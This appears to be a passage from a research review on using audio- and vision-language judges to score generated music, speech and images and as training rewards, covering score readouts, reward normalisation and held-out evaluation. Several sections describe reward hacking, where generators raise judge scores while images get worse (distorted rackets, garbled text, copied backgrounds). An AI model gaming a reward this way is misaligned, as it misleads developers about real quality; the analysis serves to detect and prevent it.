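*What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested five open judges on 2,748 music clips that experts had rated for quality and prompt match. The judges' expected quality ratings had rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.31 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.61 between one expert and the average of the others.

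Their paper contains two small comparisons of readouts. On 413 clips, Qwen2-Audio's expected rating had a correlation of 0.198 with expert ratings, while the digit from greedy decoding had 0.005. On 300 clips, they also compared the expected rating of prompt match with a yes-probability, and the yes-probability with a probability that the judge wrote as a number:

| Judge | Expected rating, 1 to 5 | Yes-probability | Written probability minus yes-probability |
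|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.16 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.38 | 0.33 | +0.01 |

The yes-probability had a higher correlation than the written probability for the four weaker judges, but not for Qwen3-Omni, the strongest. The written probabilities were coarse, with each judge's three most common values making up 54% to 98% of its answers. With 300 clips, a correlation can easily be off by 0.1, so the comparison is weak evidence about any single judge.

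The judges' outputs also depended on things other than the music. When Music Flamingo compared two clips played in sequence, it chose the second clip in both orders for 99% of pairs. The correlation between its scores and expert quality ratings, computed over all the clips, ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 depending on how the request was worded, even though the score was an expected rating for every wording.

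Separate questions may help with music too. *MQAScore* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks about one genre, instrument, mood, vocal quality or use at a time and takes the probability of "yes". With Qwen3-Omni, the AUROC for telling a correct mood from a contradictory one was 0.943, compared with 0.776 when the question contained the whole caption. This comparison is biased towards the separate questions because it pools scores over different captions, and the rest of a caption can raise or lower the whole-caption score. The clips were existing recordings, and there was no written-verdict baseline.

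### Judges of generated speech

For speech, the evidence comes mainly from written verdicts. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected 860 synthetic utterances, many with deliberate errors, and had three linguists mark ten kinds of fault. They then asked four audio judges for a verdict of 0 for a flawed utterance or 1 for a perfect one.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, given the transcript and asked only about naturalness, had a Kendall correlation with the linguists of 0.41 on wrong sounds and 0.31 on misplaced word stress. Its correlations on unsuitable intonation and speaking rate were 0.08 and 0.12, not distinguishable from chance. When asked to score all ten aspects separately, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio 2 Mini gave every utterance the same score on nearly every aspect, so the correlations for those aspects were undefined.

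Token probabilities might have separated some of those utterances, but Bamgbose and colleagues didn't record them. Results in *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (2026) hint that written ratings can lose information. Qwen2-Audio's written ratings of speech quality correlated at −0.03 with human scores. When it described the speech instead and a text model turned the description into a rating, the correlation rose to 0.04–0.25, depending on sampling temperature.

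Models that judge speech can also have preferences that listeners don't share. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), the model judges consistently preferred speech with richer content, while 15 human listeners split almost evenly.

No published test on generated speech seems to compare written verdicts with probabilities while keeping the judge and the question the same. The utterances to which Qwen3-Omni gave identical scores would be a good place to start. The model's weights are open, so anyone can read the probabilities behind those scores.

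## What happens when the score becomes a training reward?

Developers also use judges' scores to train generators. In *group-based* training, the generator makes several images for one prompt and the judge scores each of them. Training then makes images like the better ones more likely and images like the worse ones less likely. How strongly each image counts depends on its *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

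Flow-GRPO, a common method of this kind, normalises scores in this way, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes.

Suppose a judge answers "yes" to all four images in a group. Every verdict scores 1, so no image is above or below the mean, and the group gives no direction for improvement. If the rewards are instead the yes-probabilities, say 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.71, the mean is 0.87, the standard deviation is 0.10, and the advantages are +0.98, +0.58, +0.08 and −1.64. Training then steers the generator mainly away from the fourth image.

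Unanimous verdicts become more common as the generator improves. If each image passes 90% of the time, 28% of groups of 12 get only "yes" answers. At a 98% pass rate, 78% do.

Only score differences within a group matter here. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), which uses a renormalised yes-probability as one of its rewards, therefore tests rewards mainly by how often they rank two images for the same prompt correctly. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026) tried several ways of choosing training prompts. Choosing those with the most varied scores worked best by a small margin, reaching 0.83 on GenEval against 0.80 and 0.82 for two alternatives.

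A wider spread of scores doesn't in itself make a judge more useful for training. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one judge of edited images on GPT-4.1's ratings and another on GPT-5's. The two were equally accurate, but the first had more widely spread scores, and using it as the reward produced a slightly better image editor (6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 graded the edits, and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 did). They attribute the improvement to the wider spread. But they trained the editor with Flow-GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores and so cancels any uniform stretching, so the first judge must have differed in some other way too.

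### When normalising magnifies noise

The same division causes trouble when all the images are good. The table shows two invented groups of edits for the instruction "change the car to red".

| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits of mixed quality | 0.90, 0.60, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.21 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Four successful edits | 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.007 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

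A difference of 0.02, which may be noise, influences the generator as much as a difference of 0.60. *UNIWORLD-V2* therefore discards groups whose mean is above 0.9 and whose standard deviation is below 0.05. This removes the second group, where scores differ by 0.02, and keeps the first. It also keeps groups in which every score is close to 0.05, although dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise there just as much.

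Another solution is to divide by the standard deviation of all the scores in the batch. If that deviation is 0.2, the best edit in the first group gets +1.5 and the best in the second only +0.05. *UNIWORLD-V2* mentions this option, and if its training used it, that could explain why filtering helped so little. On GEdit-Bench, a test of image editing, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score from 7.54 to 7.74, and adding filtering raised it to 7.76.

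*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the same problem with CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, whose scores barely differ among images for the same prompt. *AR-GRPO* (2025) rounds such scores to three levels so that the generator can't exploit tiny differences. Rounding removes real differences as well as spurious ones, so it brings back some of the ties.

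*UNIWORLD-V2* trained FLUX.1-Kontext with the expected rating as the reward. The model's score rose from 6.00 to 6.74 on GEdit-Bench and from 3.71 to 4.02 on ImgEdit, which GPT-4.1 grades. In a user study, people preferred the trained version to the original for both instruction following and image quality, so the generator did improve. The training experiments varied the algorithm, the judge's size and the filtering, but not how the score was read from the judge, so they don't show how much using the probabilities contributed.

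Two experiments weakly suggest that probabilities make better training rewards than written ratings. Luo and colleagues trained the image editor OmniGen2 on ratings that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote as text, and its GEdit-Bench score fell from 6.28 to 6.22. In *UNIWORLD-V2*, training on probabilities from a 7-billion-parameter judge raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score from 7.54 to 7.66. The experiments also used different editors and training algorithms, which could explain the different results.

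### RewardDance: the probability that one image is better

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare a new image with a reference image for the same prompt. The reward is the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. The judge also ranks up to 16 images that the generator made before it was trained with this reward, and the best become the references.

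RewardDance trains the generator with ReFL, which doesn't use groups. ReFL calculates how small changes to the image would change the reward and adjusts the generator accordingly. A written verdict wouldn't work here, because it usually stays the same when the image changes slightly.

People then checked whether images for 240 prompts showed the key elements of each prompt. The table gives these scores out of 100 for two generators, along with each judge's accuracy on preference data outside its training set.

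| Judge | Accuracy | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training with a judge | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger judges also helped more with video. In text-to-video comparisons, the trained generator's win rate minus its loss rate was 28 percentage points with the smallest judge and 49 with the largest.

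The yes-probability itself explains little of this. Wu and colleagues compared it with an 8-billion-parameter judge that outputs its score through an added layer. Without a reference image, switching to the yes-probability raised the human score by 0.8 points on FLUX.1-dev and 0.3 on Seedream-3.0. Adding the reference image raised it by another 1.4 and 0.6 points. Both methods produce fine-grained scores, so the test doesn't compare probabilities with written verdicts.

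RewardDance also claims to resolve *reward hacking*, where a generator raises its score without getting better. Its evidence is that scores stayed varied throughout training with the 26-billion-parameter judge but became nearly uniform with the smallest judges. Uniform high scores can be a sign that the generator is repeating one trick, but a generator that satisfied every prompt would get them too. Varied scores don't rule out hacking either. The human ratings are better evidence and show real gains in how well the images match their prompts, but they wouldn't reveal whether the images had become uglier or less natural.

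### Prompt likelihood against yes-probability

Huang and colleagues tested different rewards on BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. The table compares SpectraReward, their prompt-likelihood score, with a rating from 1 to 5, a single yes-probability, and DVReward, which combines the judge's confidence over a list of questions. The last two columns give scores for short and long prompts on TIIF-Bench, where GPT-4.1 was the grader.

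| Reward | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| One yes-probability | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Many questions (DVReward) | 88.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Prompt likelihood | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Training with the rating made the generator worse, and the single yes-probability hardly helped, even though it agrees well with human raters elsewhere. The judge may be the reason. BAGEL scored its own images in the prompt-likelihood row, so it was probably also the judge for the rating and the single yes-probability. If it answers "yes" with near certainty to most images, the score differences within a group are mostly noise. A stronger judge might do better.

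Using the list of questions as the reward gave scores within two points of those from using the prompt likelihood on every test, so answer probabilities can work as a reward. The training algorithm also mattered, since DVReward reached only 85.0, 78.9 and 79.5 with a different one, AlphaGRPO.

A larger judge wasn't always better. Training with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge gave 88.3 on GenEval, while Qwen3-VL-235B gave 86.8. RewardDance's judges, which improved steadily with size, were trained on preference data to judge images, while Huang and colleagues used general models without further training.

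### Why optimisation finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an image plus an independent error with the same variance. The score then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, which is good for a judge. If we generate 16 images and keep the one with the highest score, its score will be about 2.5 units above average, where one unit is the standard deviation of quality. Half of that increase is quality and half is error in the image's favour, because choosing the highest score selects for both.

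Unlike selection, training can lead the generator to make images that it would never have produced by chance and that the judge was never tested on. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev with a reward model that had learned from about five million human votes. The reward kept rising, but the actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. Reward models of this kind also encouraged unrequested, garbled text and a photorealistic look in images meant to be cartoons.

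The reward also includes two checklists, one for what the prompt requests and one for unwanted additions. Qwen3.6-27B answers each question with a verdict, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. With about 18 questions per prompt, the first checklist alone gives a fairly fine-grained score without using probabilities. The same model also checks for known tricks such as garbled text. If it finds one, the image loses any positive reward from the preference model. An image without tricks earns nothing extra, which avoids rewarding the generator for satisfying the detector.

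In blind votes by users, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, that means the trained model would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4 gained 20 points, from 1204 to 1224, which is not much more than the new score's 13-point margin of error.

### A reward that doesn't notice bent rackets

Hong, Kao and colleagues (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, including an object detector, HPS, and ORM, which uses token probabilities to score how well an image matches its prompt. Training on each reward raised that reward's own score, but results on VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which were not used in training, did not improve consistently. The images also had distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged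 into each other.

To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such artifacts. ORM scored the clean image higher in 39 pairs, the flawed one higher in 14, and both the same in 149. In two of the four pairs that the paper shows, it gave both images exactly 1.0, and in a third it gave both 0. Token probabilities can therefore tie almost as often as verdicts if they are close enough to 0 or 1. ORM's question was about whether the image matched the prompt, so a flaw such as a bent racket would do little to lower the score.

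Asking about the artifacts helped. Hong and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts and used the renormalised probability of "no" as the score. The clean image scored higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, after an automatic search for the best wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. When they added this score to ORM in training, GPT-4o rated the images' realism at 0.56, compared with 0.48 for ORM alone.

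But GPT-4o had rated the original generator's realism at only 0.36, so by this measure ORM had made the images more realistic. Realism declined most clearly in the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, from 0.55 to 0.47 after training with HPS. All of these rewards missed artifacts, but not all of them made the images worse overall.

The judge's size also seems to affect reward hacking. In *UNIWORLD-V2*, an editor trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge produced edits that drifted from the original image. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the problem.

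### Can the same judge train and grade a generator?

In the example with 16 images, scores from the judge that made the selection would show a gain of 2.5 units, twice the real gain. Scores from a second judge with independent errors would, on average, show the real gain of 1.25 units. This is the reason to use *held-out* judges, which play no part in training.

Miao and colleagues trained an image editor with verified ratings from Qwen3-VL-8B, then graded it with both that model and the larger Qwen3.5-plus. The table shows how much the ratings changed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

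| Criterion | Training judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the object | +0.80 | +1.01 |
| Fidelity to the scene | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| How naturally the two fit together | +0.98 | +0.41 |
| Compliance with the instruction | +0.57 | +0.72 |
| Visual quality | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The training judge's scores didn't overstate the overall improvement. But its scores for how naturally the object fits the scene, the criterion that requires the most reasoning from a judge, rose more than twice as much as the held-out judge's. Both judges belong to the Qwen family, so they may also share mistakes that comparing them can't reveal. People preferred the trained editor to the original 67% of the time.

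Asking the same judge model a different question can also reveal reward hacking. When Miao and colleagues had the judge rate all five criteria at once during training, the editing model learned to copy the background scene and ignore the object. When the same judge rated each criterion separately, it gave 4.86 for fidelity to the scene but only 1.42 for compliance with the instruction, down from 3.66.

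Training a model on a benchmark's score makes that benchmark a poor guide to the model's quality. Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 once with the GenEval score and once with SpectraReward. The GenEval-trained version scored higher on GenEval (92.8 versus 85.7) but lower on long TIIF-Bench prompts (75.3 versus 84.6).

The held-out measure must also be able to detect the damage. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* found that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a GenEval-based reward barely changed an automatic aesthetic score, which went from 5.45 to 5.44. That is only mildly reassuring, because in the test by Hong and colleagues an aesthetic score of this kind was higher for the clean image than for the one with artifacts in only 84 of 202 pairs.

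Human raters can notice faults that nobody thought to ask a judge about. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compared a new training method with Flow-GRPO. The two reached comparable benchmark scores, but when PickScore was the reward, people preferred the new method's image quality 70% of the time. A developer who trains with a judge should therefore have people compare sample images from before and after training, on appearance as well as prompt match.
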